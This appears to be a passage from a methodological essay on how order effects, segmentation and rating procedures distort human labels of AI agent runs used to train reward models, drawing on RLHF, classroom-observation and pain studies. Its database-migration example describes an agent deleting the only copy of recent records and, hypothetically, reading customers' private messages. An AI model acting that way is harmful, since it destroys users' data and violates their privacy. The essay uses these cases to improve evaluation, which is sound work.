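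This is a problem for boundaries at changes of state, because a crash or a passing test is a low or high point that can distort a score. Fixed-length segments avoid the problem on average, since their boundaries don't depend on what the agent did, but they can separate a command from its error message, so that neither labeler sees both. Subtasks keep related steps together but can be very long, so it makes sense to set a maximum length. Whoever marks the subtasks shouldn't know whether the run succeeded. If a run has a serious error near a boundary, half of the labelers can see the run divided one way and half another, and averaging their labels reduces the influence of either division.

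*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) offers a practical way to choose the segment length. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of agents learning to play Atari games and control simulated robots, rather than whole episodes. An average choice took three to five seconds. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip, but for longer clips, rating time grew roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to pick the shortest clip length at which this linear relationship held.

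The same pilot is easy to run on agent logs. Suppose labelers take 60 seconds to score a two-step segment, 65 seconds for five steps, 120 for ten and 240 for twenty. From five steps upwards, scoring time is roughly proportional to length. Shortening segments from five steps to two saves only 5 seconds per segment, because labelers spend most of the minute working out the context, and it raises the time per step from 13 seconds to 30. By this criterion, five steps would be the choice.

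Very short segments can also be impossible to judge. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that getting the same results from single frames would have taken many more comparisons. On the Atari game Qbert, their agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and they suggest the short clips may have confused the raters.

They used clips for reasons other than order effects, but their preference model assumes that a rater doesn't care when things happen within a clip. They mention discounting (giving less weight to later rewards) as a reasonable alternative. Assuming indifference to timing is much safer for a two-second clip than for a log that takes three hours to read.

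A more recent analysis makes the choice of length depend on the labeling budget. *SP3O* derives a bound on the error in estimating how good an agent is from judgments of its segments. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in a segment and $N$ is the total number of steps the evaluator views. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The evaluator must also guess how well things will go after the segment ends, and $\nu$ is the largest possible error in that guess.

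The square-root term grows with $L$, because the same amount of viewing covers fewer segments when they are longer. The last term shrinks with $L$, because a longer segment leaves less to guess. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, going from 5 steps to 20 doubles the square-root term and reduces the factor multiplying the guessing error from 0.81 to 0.38. A bigger budget shrinks only the square-root term, so it favors longer segments.

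In a test with a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the number of viewed steps, as the formula predicts. But the evaluator was a program that calculated preferences from the true rewards and from what actually happened in the rest of the run, so it had no order effects or fatigue. Knox and colleagues also used synthetic preferences when they varied segment length in their delivery game. They say longer segments give information that is harder to use but covers more of the agent's moves. Neither analysis includes human order effects, which are another reason to keep segments short.

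### What people miss when they see only one segment

Agent steps depend on each other much more than bursts of noise do. In Zhao and colleagues' failed coding runs, the decisive error typically came at step 7 and its first visible symptom at step 16. Ten-step segments would put the error in the first segment and the symptom in the second. A labeler who sees only the first segment may give full marks to a command that silently failed, while the labeler of the second may penalize work that was sensible given what the agent knew.

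Segment boundaries can also separate an error from its repair. The median recovery in that study took five steps. If errors are equally likely at every position in a ten-step segment, a recovery of that length will end in the next segment half of the time. The first segment's labeler then records a mistake with no repair, and the next segment's labeler sees a repair without knowing what was wrong.

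The note in step 3 of the procedure can restore part of the missing context. It might list the files that exist, the tests that fail and the instructions that still apply. It shouldn't mention how the run ends, or the ending will influence every segment's score. It also shouldn't evaluate earlier work ("the agent has done well so far"), because that would create carryover even between labelers who never see the same segment. Someone has to write these notes, and even a factual note can omit a detail that later matters.

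Context also takes time to read. If a 150-step run has 15 segments and the labeler needs an extra minute to get oriented in each, cutting adds 15 minutes. LongRCA Bench annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per run, so at their pace labeling would take roughly 40 to 50% longer. Using a different labeler for each segment would take even longer, since none of them could rely on having read the earlier segments.

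### Turning segment scores into one label

The rule for combining segment scores determines how much one terrible segment affects a run's overall score. Suppose an agent has to move a shop's order records to a new database. It plans the move, sets up the new database, copies the records, checks them and deletes the old database. Labelers score each of these five segments from 0 to 10, and a separate check of the final database gives 10 if every order is there and 0 if not.

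In a clumsy run, the agent works inefficiently but moves everything. In a repaired run, it works well but forgets the latest month while copying, notices during the check and copies the missing orders. The third run starts the same way, but the agent checks only old orders, finds nothing wrong and deletes the only copy of the latest month. To a judge who sees only the last segment, the deletion looks like careful tidying, so the judge can give the repaired run and the third run the same score.

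| Run | Segment scores | Result | Mean | Minimum | Half result, half mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 10 | 6.0 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Repaired | 9, 9, 1, 9, 9 | 10 | 7.4 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Lost data | 9, 9, 1, 9, 9 | 0 | 7.4 | 1 | 3.7 |

The mean ranks the run that lost data above the clumsy run that completed the task. A single bad segment also lowers the mean less as runs get longer. For example, one score of 1 among nineteen 9s gives a mean of 8.6. The minimum reflects the bad segment, but it gives the repaired run an equally low score, so an agent trained on such labels would have no incentive to fix its mistakes.

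Taking the minimum also penalizes long runs by accident. Suppose every segment deserves a 7 and labelers' scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five scores averages about 5.8, and the lowest of twenty about 5.1.

The outcome-plus-process rule in the last column gives a fixed weight $w$ to the result $O$ and the rest to the mean segment score $\bar q$:

$$\text{label}=w\,O+(1-w)\,\bar q$$

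This rule is the only one of the three that separates the repaired run from the run that lost data. Any weight above about 12% puts the clumsy run ahead of the run that lost data, so the weight doesn't have to be one half. The rule openly gives the ending extra influence, by the same amount for every labeler, and bases that influence on the state the agent left behind rather than on the impression its last few steps made.

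It misses harm that doesn't affect the result. If the 1 stands for reading customers' private messages, the final database is complete and the label is still 8.7. Developers can add a veto that applies if any of a short list of such violations occurs anywhere in the run. The list has to exist before labeling starts, so that no one decides which violations are serious after seeing how the run turned out.

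Some projects never calculate an overall label. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model directly to people's choices between clips and trained the agent to seek a high total of predicted rewards. This in effect adds up the segments' scores, so it has the same weakness as the mean. Enough good steps can outweigh a fatal one, unless the reward model has learned to give the fatal step a very large penalty.

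### Segmentation in an automated evaluator

In the closest test on agent runs, software does the judging. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator for agents that operate websites and apps through the screen. A language model reads the list of actions, without screenshots, and divides the run into subtasks. A model that can also process images then examines each subtask, marks it as a success, a partial success or a failure, and explains any errors. Finally, a model uses these diagnoses to decide whether the agent completed the whole task.

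Zhai and colleagues compared GUIDE's verdicts with human labels on 932 runs from an e-commerce company. GUIDE matched the human labels on 95.8% of the runs. WebJudge, the best of the rival evaluators, matched them on 90.5%. It selects key screenshots from a run and judges them all at once. The difference between the two was largest on long runs.

| Steps in the run | GUIDE | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
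| Under 10 | 97.6% | 92.9% |
| 10–20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| 20–30 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| 30–40 | 96.1% | 89.5% |
| 40–50 | 95.9% | 85.3% |
| 50–80 | 93.2% | 75.0% |

The two systems differed in more than segmentation, so Zhai and colleagues also removed parts of GUIDE one at a time. A single model call on the whole run, with no segments and no structured diagnosis, was right 85.6% of the time. With segments but only a verdict on each, accuracy was 93.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the detailed error analysis. Applying the detailed diagnosis to the undivided run gave 74.1%, lower than the single call. They attribute this to instructions written for short subtasks, so comparing against that figure exaggerates the benefit of segmentation.

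Another variant used a combining rule much like the minimum, which counted a run as a failure if any subtask was less than a full success. Accuracy dropped to 87.4%. The variant passed only 69.3% of the 345 successful runs, compared with 93.6% for the full system, so it wrongly failed about 106 runs while the full system wrongly failed about 22. It was slightly better at catching failures, wrongly passing about 11 runs compared with 17 for the full system. Zhai and colleagues attribute the wrongly failed runs to agents that failed at an intermediate subtask and then recovered, like the repaired run in the database example.

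The full system does better because a model weighs the diagnoses freely. To copy that design with people, a labeler would have to read all the segment notes and form an overall impression, which brings back the judgment in which order effects arise. A formula that combines outcome and process can avoid penalizing repaired errors without that overall judgment, although it will miss some cases that a thoughtful reader would catch.

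Dividing a run into subtasks seems easy to automate. A model rated 99.4% of about 3,300 subtasks as usable, and its ratings agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 200 (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). But the runs averaged only 19 steps and between three and four subtasks each. Dividing a 150-step run in a codebase could be much harder.

GUIDE uses language models as judges, so it doesn't show that segments reduce order effects in human labelers. Zhai and colleagues attribute its advantage to the smaller amount of material in each model call, not to a more even weighting of early and late steps. They measured accuracy against people's pass-or-fail verdicts, so if those people had overweighted endings, an evaluator that also did so would have scored well.

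Developers can test whether segmenting reduces the order effect for their own labelers by running the planted-defect test with two groups, one judging whole runs and the other scoring segments. Applying a pass mark to the combined segment scores gives verdicts to compare with the first group's. With the earlier example's failure rates of 30% for early defects and 45% for late ones, detecting a halving of that gap with 80% power takes about 1,300 verdicts for each combination of protocol and defect position, or more than 5,000 in total. Comparing numerical scores instead of verdicts would reduce that number, because a pass mark discards the difference between a narrow failure and a complete one.

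## Changing the order in which material is shown

Labelers still read a segmented run in some order. *Counterbalancing* varies that order across labelers so that order effects cancel in the average. It doesn't improve any one person's judgment. Labelers who overweight whatever they saw last will still do so, but that won't always be the end of the run.

Four procedures change the order or let the labeler change it, and they counter different order effects.

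| Procedure | What it can cancel | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two episodes in a pair | A preference for the episode seen first or second | Uneven weighting within each episode |
| Reverse the segments for half of the labelers | A one-sided tilt toward the beginning or the end | Too little or too much weight on the middle |
| Scatter segments among labelers in random order | Carryover between neighboring segments, and drift that would hit some episodes more than others | Misjudgments caused by missing context |
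| Let labelers replay freely | Possibly some of the advantage of the last part seen | Extra weight on whatever people choose to replay |

### Swapping the two members of a pair

Half of the labelers see episode A before episode B, and the other half see B before A. If labelers favor the episode they see second, A and B benefit equally often.

Changing which episode labelers read first does not correct how they weight the parts within each episode. Take the earlier example of two equally good runs, where A ends badly and B ends well. Suppose labelers choose B 75% of the time when they read it second and 65% when they read it first. Averaging the two orders gives 70%, which removes the advantage of coming second, but the correct figure is 50%. The remaining 20 points come from labelers overweighting B's good ending, which is the same in both orders.

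Swapping is still worth doing, because it separates a preference for a position from a difference in quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected human comparisons of pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the later response may have made a stronger impression. When annotators scored each response separately, the second also got the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits either explanation. Showing each pair in both orders would help to distinguish the two explanations, because annotators would tend to prefer a better response in either position.

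*AgentLens* (2026) applies this idea to pairs of runs by coding agents. Let $s(A,B)$ be the judge's score for how much better the second run is when A comes first and B second. Two judgments of the same pair then give

$$\text{effect}=\frac{s(A,B)-s(B,A)}{2},\qquad \text{residual}=\frac{s(A,B)+s(B,A)}{2}$$

The effect measures the difference between the agents, and the residual measures the influence of order. When the judge compared the end results of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, the scores were −0.39 with Opus first and 0.35 with Opus second. The effect is −0.37, in favor of Opus, and the residual is −0.02. Across ten such checks, no residual was larger than 0.04 in either direction. The formulas work just as well on human ratings, but the judge in these checks was a language model that relied mainly on an earlier written review of each run, so the small residuals are weak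 evidence about people who read two long logs in a row.

Preferences look weaker than they are even when every pair is shown equally often in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines language models choosing between two texts, and in the median set of choices, order decided 40% of the items. Suppose order also decided 40% of people's comparisons between runs, and they picked the better run in 80% of the rest. Over both orders, the better run would win 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn that into a reward gap of 0.75, although the labelers' judgments of content imply 1.39. The reward model would therefore rank the runs correctly but learn too small a difference between them.

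Many projects randomize positions instead of balancing them exactly. In *ReactDrive* (2026), 34 raters each made up to 20 comparisons of generated driving videos, with left and right positions randomized. Randomization gives a nearly even split over hundreds of comparisons, but a single rater with 20 comparisons has about a 12% chance of a split of 14 to 6 or worse. A small labeling team should therefore use a fixed scheme. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports one for eight people who answered questions about agent runs in two viewing tools. Four people used each tool first, and exactly two people saw each run in each tool.

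### Showing the segments in reverse to half of the labelers

Reversal takes the same idea inside the episode.

1. Cut each run into segments, and keep the steps inside every segment in their original order.
2. For each run, assign equal numbers of labelers at random to the forward and the reversed order.
3. Number the segments by their true place in the run, and tell labelers which direction they are reading in.
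4. Collect the overall label after the last segment.
5. Average the forward labels and the reversed labels separately, then take the mean of the two.

If a labeler gives weight $w_k$ to the $k$-th of $n$ segments viewed, the average weight on the run's $k$-th segment is

$$\bar w_k=\frac{w_k+w_{n+1-k}}{2}$$

Take five segments and a labeler with strong recency, whose weights halve with each step back from the end.

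| Segment of the run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, forward order | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.258 | 0.516 |
| Weight, reversed order | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| Average | 0.274 | 0.161 | 0.129 | 0.161 | 0.274 |
| Equal weighting | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The first and last segments now count the same, a large improvement on a ratio of sixteen to one. The middle segment is third in both orders, so its weight doesn't change. Suppose a run deserves 9 out of 10 in four segments and 1 in the other. Under equal weighting, the bad segment lowers the score by 1.6 points wherever it falls. With forward labels alone, the drop is 0.3 points if the bad segment comes first and 4.1 if it comes last. With reversal, the drop is 2.2 points at either end and 1.0 in the middle, so an agent trained on these labels would still have an incentive to make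 its mistakes halfway through.

How much reversal helps depends on the pattern of the weights. If they rise in equal steps (0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30), reversal equalizes them exactly. If labelers overweight the beginning and the end by the same amount, reversal has no effect, because that pattern is the same in both directions. The planted-defect test can distinguish these cases.

The two orders can also produce very different labels for the same run. If the bad segment comes last, the forward labelers give 4.9 and the reversed labelers 8.7. Quality control that removes outliers can then undo the counterbalancing. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the three most similar preferences for each task and dropped the task if those three were too far apart. This filter makes sense for the short responses their annotators judged. But if three people read a run forward and two read it in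 reverse, the filter would tend to keep the three forward labels and bring back the recency effect, so any filter should be applied to each order separately.

### What a labeler learns from seeing the outcome first

An annotator who reads an episode in reverse sees the outcome before the work that led to it. If the episode ends with a failing test suite, the annotator may interpret every earlier step as part of a failure.

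In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came several steps before any visible sign of trouble. Someone reading in the original order sees the error as an ordinary command and knows roughly what the agent knew at that point. Reading in reverse makes the error easier to find because the reader has already seen the damage, but it also makes it harder to judge whether the agent could reasonably have avoided the error. This problem is worse when judges are asked which agent worked better than when they are asked which result is better, since judging results requires knowing the outcome anyway.

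Reversing the order also makes repairs harder to judge. Someone reading forward sees a mistake and then its repair, but someone reading in reverse sees the repair before knowing what it fixes, and the mistake is then the more recent impression. Averaging the two readers' judgments weights the mistake and the repair more evenly. But if the reversed reader never connected the two, averaging can't make that reader's judgment account for the repair having fixed the mistake.

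The calculation above also assumes that weight depends only on when the labeler sees a segment. If labelers give the final segment half of the weight because it contains the result, they may do so in both orders, and the average will still be one half. Reversing the order can therefore help diagnose an order effect. If the final segment loses weight when labelers see it first, at least part of its influence was probably due to recency. If its weight stays the same, labelers are probably responding to the result itself, although seeing the result first can also increase its influence by changing how they judge everything after it, which would hide a loss of recency.

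The argument for reversing agent logs is based on arithmetic. The experiments on school lessons described below used a different procedure, shuffling segments among many lessons.

### Rotating every segment through every position

The middle segment stays underweighted because reversal never moves it. Five orders are enough to move everything: 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1, 3-4-5-1-2, 4-5-1-2-3 and 5-1-2-3-4. Each segment takes each position once, so its average weight is

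$$\frac{0.032+0.065+0.129+0.258+0.516}{5}=0.2$$

Every segment gets this sum, so the weights come out equal whatever their shape. Rotation would also correct labelers who overweight both ends.

Reordering the segments can make an episode hard to follow because it shows effects before their causes. In the earlier example, where an agent moves a shop's records to a new database, a labeler who sees the order 4-5-1-2-3 watches the agent check some records and delete a database before learning what it planned to move. Whether the deletion was reckless depends on the copying, which is shown last. Four of the five orders break the sequence in this way, and a labeler who can't follow the story may weight the segments by how understandable they were. The arithmetic then fails because the weights no longer depend on position alone.

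A factual note before each segment can supply some of the missing history, but in a long debugging run it would have to cover a lot. Rotation works much better for runs made of unrelated tasks, such as five separate support tickets. Even there it doesn't balance carryover, because segment 3 comes right after segment 2 in four of the five orders. If segment 2 is terrible, it will usually affect the score of segment 3.

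Rotation also needs a multiple of five labels per run to make the weights equal within each run. A team with fewer labels can assign the five orders at random across its runs. The weights will then be equal on average over the dataset, but any single label may still depend mostly on one segment.

### Scattering segments among labelers

Labelers can instead score segments from many runs in shuffled order. A labeler might see the end of one run, the middle of another and, days later, the beginning of the first. A formula combines the segment scores, so nobody forms an impression of the whole run while reading. Two segments of the same run rarely appear together, which also reduces carryover between them.

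The best evidence for this comes from school lessons. Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*, used 141 videotaped lessons of 40 minutes, three from each of 47 teachers. Eight trained raters scored them on a seven-point scale for emotional support, classroom organization and instructional support. The experiment had four conditions, with two raters randomly assigned to each:

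- one rating of the whole 40 minutes,
- two 20-minute segments in their original order,
- two 20-minute segments in random order, mixed with segments from all the other teachers,
- four 10-minute segments in their original order.

When raters saw the two halves of a lesson back to back, their scores for the halves correlated at 0.76 for emotional support, 0.64 for instructional support and 0.74 for classroom organization. When raters saw the halves in random order, the correlations were all significantly lower, at 0.47, 0.40 and 0.48 respectively. Mashburn and colleagues conclude that raters seldom changed their minds from one half to the next.

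They also broke down the variance of the scores. A rater's particular reaction to a particular lesson, apart from how strict that rater was in general, accounted for 18 to 50% of the variance with ordered halves and at most 4% with shuffled ones. Carryover would produce this difference, since an impression from the first half would raise or lower both scores together. But some of the drop in correlation could come from raters being stricter in some weeks than in others, which would make two scores from different weeks match less well even without carryover.

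To measure reliability, Mashburn and colleagues used the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in teachers' average scores that reflects stable differences between teachers:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{teacher}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{teacher}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

| Condition | Emotional support | Classroom organization | Instructional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-minute rating | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
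| Two 20-minute segments, random order | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Two 20-minute segments, original order | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Four 10-minute segments, original order | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The shuffled halves did best on all three measures, but the differences in reliability were not significant. Shuffling also did not always reduce error. For emotional support, the error variance was slightly higher in random order (0.064 against 0.057), and reliability rose because scores varied more between teachers (0.195 against 0.141). The 10-minute segments did worst, perhaps because raters had too little material to judge, which is a reason not to cut agent runs very finely.

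Mashburn and colleagues say in their abstract that random order also improves validity, but their results don't support that. They measured validity by how well the ratings predicted students' test scores, after accounting for earlier achievement. For mathematics, one extra point of emotional support was associated with test scores 0.39 standard deviations higher in the shuffled condition and 0.29 higher in the ordered one. For reading, classroom organization predicted scores strongly with ordered halves (1.31) but not significantly with shuffled ones (0.30). They found no consistent effect of order on prediction, and only 14 teachers had usable mathematics results.

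With two raters per condition, differences between conditions also partly reflect differences between the raters. Scores for classroom organization averaged 5.51 with shuffled halves and 4.72 with ordered ones, but nobody can tell how much of that gap was due to the order rather than the raters. A labeling team that switches to scattered segments midway shouldn't assume that its old pass mark still represents the same standard.

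### Ranking agents and labeling single runs

Researchers in Norway later ran a similar comparison in which the same four student teachers scored lessons in both conditions. They used 30 lessons, two from each of 15 sixth-grade mathematics and science classrooms, and cut each lesson into two segments of about 20 minutes. One rater scored both halves of a lesson in the sequential condition, and a different rater scored each half in the scattered condition.

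The mean scores changed little, and none of the differences was significant. On a four-point scale, classroom management averaged 3.20 in sequence and 3.30 scattered, student support 1.96 and 2.06, and cognitive activation (how much the lesson made students think) 2.50 and 2.52. Reliability changed much more, but only for one of the two purposes the researchers considered.

| What the scores are for | Measure | Sequential | Scattered |
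|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing classrooms | Classroom management | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| | Student support | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| | Cognitive activation | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Judging single lessons | Classroom management | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| | Student support | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | Cognitive activation | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Scattering made the scores much better at telling classrooms apart. For single lessons, two measures rose slightly and one fell.

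However, the two conditions differed in more than order. The sequential condition had one rater per lesson and two per classroom, while the scattered condition had two per lesson and four per classroom. Averaging over more raters usually raises reliability, whatever the order. The sequential design also could not separate a rater's liking for a lesson from its quality, so the liking counted as a real difference between lessons. That would make the sequential scores look more reliable than they were for single lessons and less reliable than they were for classrooms. The estimates are also rough because there were only 15 classrooms.

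If the parallel holds, a classroom corresponds to an agent and a lesson to one of its runs. Scattering would then help a developer who has several labeled runs from each of two agents and wants to know which agent is better. It is unclear whether scattering helps with labels on single runs, which reward models learn from. Mashburn and colleagues' coefficients don't answer this, because they were also about teachers, with three lessons each.

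Neither experiment involved agent logs, where scattering would probably lose more context, because half a lesson makes sense by itself more often than a slice of a coding run does. A rater can see whether a teacher explains things clearly without knowing what happened twenty minutes earlier, but a labeler who sees an agent delete a file needs to know whether anything depended on it.

### Side-by-side clips that loop

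Labelers can also control the order by replaying the episode. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, collected preferences this way for four simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Each comparison showed two short videos side by side, looping with no time limit. Sixty-two people each compared ten pairs per task on a scale from 0 to 10.

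Bewley and Lecue argue that biases from the order of the two episodes "should not be in effect" when both play at once. They also hoped that looping the clips, which lets people review every part many times, would partially mitigate the peak-end effect. Both are assumptions, because they didn't compare side-by-side clips with consecutive ones, or looping clips with clips that played once.

The first assumption is plausible for two short videos, although a person can only look closely at one at a time and may habitually start with the one on the left. Randomly swapping the sides keeps this habit from consistently favoring either video.

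Looping a clip might counter order effects if viewers stop watching at random points, because every part of the clip would then be equally likely to be the last one seen. Over many viewers, looping would act like rotation while keeping the causal order intact within each pass. But people probably don't stop at random. They may wait for the clip to finish or stop right after a crash, which leaves the ending or the crash freshest in memory. Looping may also leave primacy untouched, since everyone's first pass starts at the beginning.

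Side-by-side looping doesn't work for a log that takes three hours to read. Labelers replay such a log by scrolling back, and they choose where to scroll. Someone who suspects an early mistake will check for it, while someone who is satisfied with the ending may not look at the opening again. Replay could then strengthen a first impression instead of correcting it. A developer can test this by planting defects in the logs, then letting half of the labelers scroll back and limiting the others to a single pass.

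### Order across a labeling session

A labeler's standards can shift between episodes as well as within them. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found that an item's score in three crowdsourced datasets depended on the items just before it. A poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that annotators' judgments changed with the order of the items.

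One annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. Each annotator saw the texts in a separate random order, which the paper suggests may explain part of the disagreement between annotators. When all labelers see the same order, they share the same distortion and may agree on it, but separate orders make the distortion show up as disagreement, which averaging can reduce.

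Slower changes build up over a session or a project. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 crowd workers who each labeled 200 small images. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably as they worked. One improved over the first images, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Simply comparing the first and second halves could miss much of that pattern.

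*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three annotators through successive batches of texts. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell fastest. This looks like fatigue, although a batch with more similar texts would also produce longer runs.

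A team can check for drift by repeating some items without telling the annotators. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators judge whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying, and secretly repeated 80 of the items. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. The direction of the changes matters more than the number. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which suggests noise. The second switched to it twice and never away, which is too few changes to show a trend. But the second annotator labeled 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on different days, so a small set of repeats can miss a shift that is visible in the overall rate.

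Because the items appeared in random order, that shift affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the absolute rates. Similarly, if labelers grow stricter during a project and the runs of two agents are shuffled together, both agents' scores will fall about equally. But if the team labels all of one agent's runs in March and the other's in April, the second agent will look worse just because the labelers had grown stricter.

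Changing the order of runs matters especially when people label them while the agent is still training, because rising scores may mean that the agent improved or that the labelers became more lenient. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) faced the same problem in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, with 458 teachers over two years, where both the teaching and the raters' behavior could change. Mixing some earlier runs into each new batch helps to separate the two explanations, because the earlier runs haven't changed. Each repeat of a long log adds reading time. Labelers may also recognize a run they have already judged, so it is better to give old runs to people who haven't seen them.

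Shuffling can't remove a shift that affects every rater throughout the project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could change what raters prefer, and that averaging wouldn't cancel the change if it pushed many raters the same way. They present this as a hypothesis and include a plan for testing it. If they are right, the remedy is to change the labelers' breaks, workload and support.

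## Collecting ratings while the labeler watches

Scattering the segments of an episode removes context that labelers often need. Running ratings keep that context because one person rates the whole episode in its original order while reading or watching it. Developers can then calculate the overall label from these ratings, or ask the labeler for one as usual and hope that the earlier ratings have made it reflect the episode more evenly.

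Labelers can rate a video continuously with a slider, but they read logs at their own pace, so a prompt after each segment makes more sense for logs. The most important choice is the wording of the prompt. Labelers who are asked "How good was the work in this part?" give a *momentary rating*, which covers only the current part. If the question is "How good is the run so far?", they give a *cumulative rating*, which covers everything up to that point.

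Labelers asked to rate how an agent is doing at each moment can easily slip into rating the whole episode so far. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), people watched an agent that was supposed to collect apples and drew a line whose height showed "how well it's doing at that moment". Someone who had just seen the agent collect five apples and then stand still might still keep the line high.

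### Averaging cumulative ratings creates a new order effect

If a run has four segments that deserve an 8 and one that deserves a 3, accurate momentary ratings average 7 wherever the bad segment falls. For cumulative ratings, we assume that each answer moves 40% of the way from the previous answer to the new segment's score, as in the running-average version of the belief-adjustment model.

| Position of the bad segment | Cumulative ratings | Last rating | Average of all five |
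|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| First | 3, 5, 6.2, 6.9, 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The last rating shows recency, since a late bad segment hurts the run more. The average shows strong primacy, because the first segment influences all five answers and the last segment influences only one. Better labelers wouldn't solve this. If every answer were the exact average of the segments so far, the average of the $n$ answers would still give the $j$-th segment a weight of

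$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

With five segments, that is 46% for the first and 4% for the last.

In theory, a team can recover each segment's score from cumulative ratings. If $C_k$ is the exact average after $k$ segments, the $k$-th segment's score is $kC_k-(k-1)C_{k-1}$. But this calculation multiplies the labeler's errors. If each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the error in the recovered score for the tenth segment has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, which makes the score useless on a ten-point scale. A team that plans to average the ratings should therefore ask for momentary ones.

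Developers sometimes want early work to carry extra weight. In *ACAP* (2026), annotators watch recordings of robots without knowing which control program produced them, and mark when the robot first reaches each milestone. A robot that has to put four flowers in a vase gets 25% for each one. The area under the resulting progress curve summarizes the run. Over 100 seconds, a robot that places its flowers at 10, 20, 30 and 100 seconds gets an area of 60%, while one that places them at 70, 80, 90 and 100 seconds gets 15%, even though both finish at the same time. This measure makes sense if early progress is valuable in itself, but not if the developers only care how well the robot handled the flowers.

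### Momentary ratings in two pain experiments

Ariely's pain experiments provide some of the best evidence that momentary ratings can weaken the influence of an ending. In the first, Ariely applied heat to the forearms of 20 people for 10 or 14 seconds at a time, and they rated the overall pain after each of 64 trials. Some of the heat patterns were mirror images with the same total heat. People rated the patterns that ended hot as more painful, by about one standard deviation of each person's ratings. A hot ending always came with a rising trend in these patterns, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

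The second experiment used a vise that pressed on a finger for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Forty people went through the same 21 stimuli twice. In one block they gave only an overall rating after each trial. In the other they also moved a cursor throughout the trial to show how much it hurt at each moment. Half of the participants started with each block.

| Pressure pattern | Overall rating only | Momentary ratings as well |
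|---|---|---|
| Rising | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Falling | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| *Gap* | *10.6* | *3.8* |
| Falling, then rising | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Rising, then falling | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| *Gap* | *4.6* | *2.6* |

Momentary ratings cut the gap in overall ratings between steadily rising and steadily falling pressure by almost two thirds. For the pressure patterns that changed direction halfway, the reduction was a bit under half. In Ariely and Zauberman's later noise experiment, running ratings cut the gap between rising and falling patterns by a third.

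Ariely suggests that people drew on their own cursor movements when they gave the overall rating, which pulled it toward the average of their momentary ratings. His regressions are consistent with this. After accounting for the peak, the ending and the rate of change, a higher average momentary rating was associated with a higher overall rating when people had used the cursor, but with a lower one when they hadn't.

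He leaves open whether the cursor changed how people remembered the pain or only what they reported. A labeling team may not need to know, since only the report goes into the training data.

### Step-by-step judgments of guilt

The belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect when people revise their opinion after each item of mixed evidence. Asking for frequent ratings could therefore strengthen the effect of the ending rather than weaken it.

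Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found this pattern in judgments of guilt. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defense. Some participants answered after every piece, and others only after each set of four. Each time, they estimated the probability of guilt from all the evidence so far (a cumulative rating) and chose a verdict.

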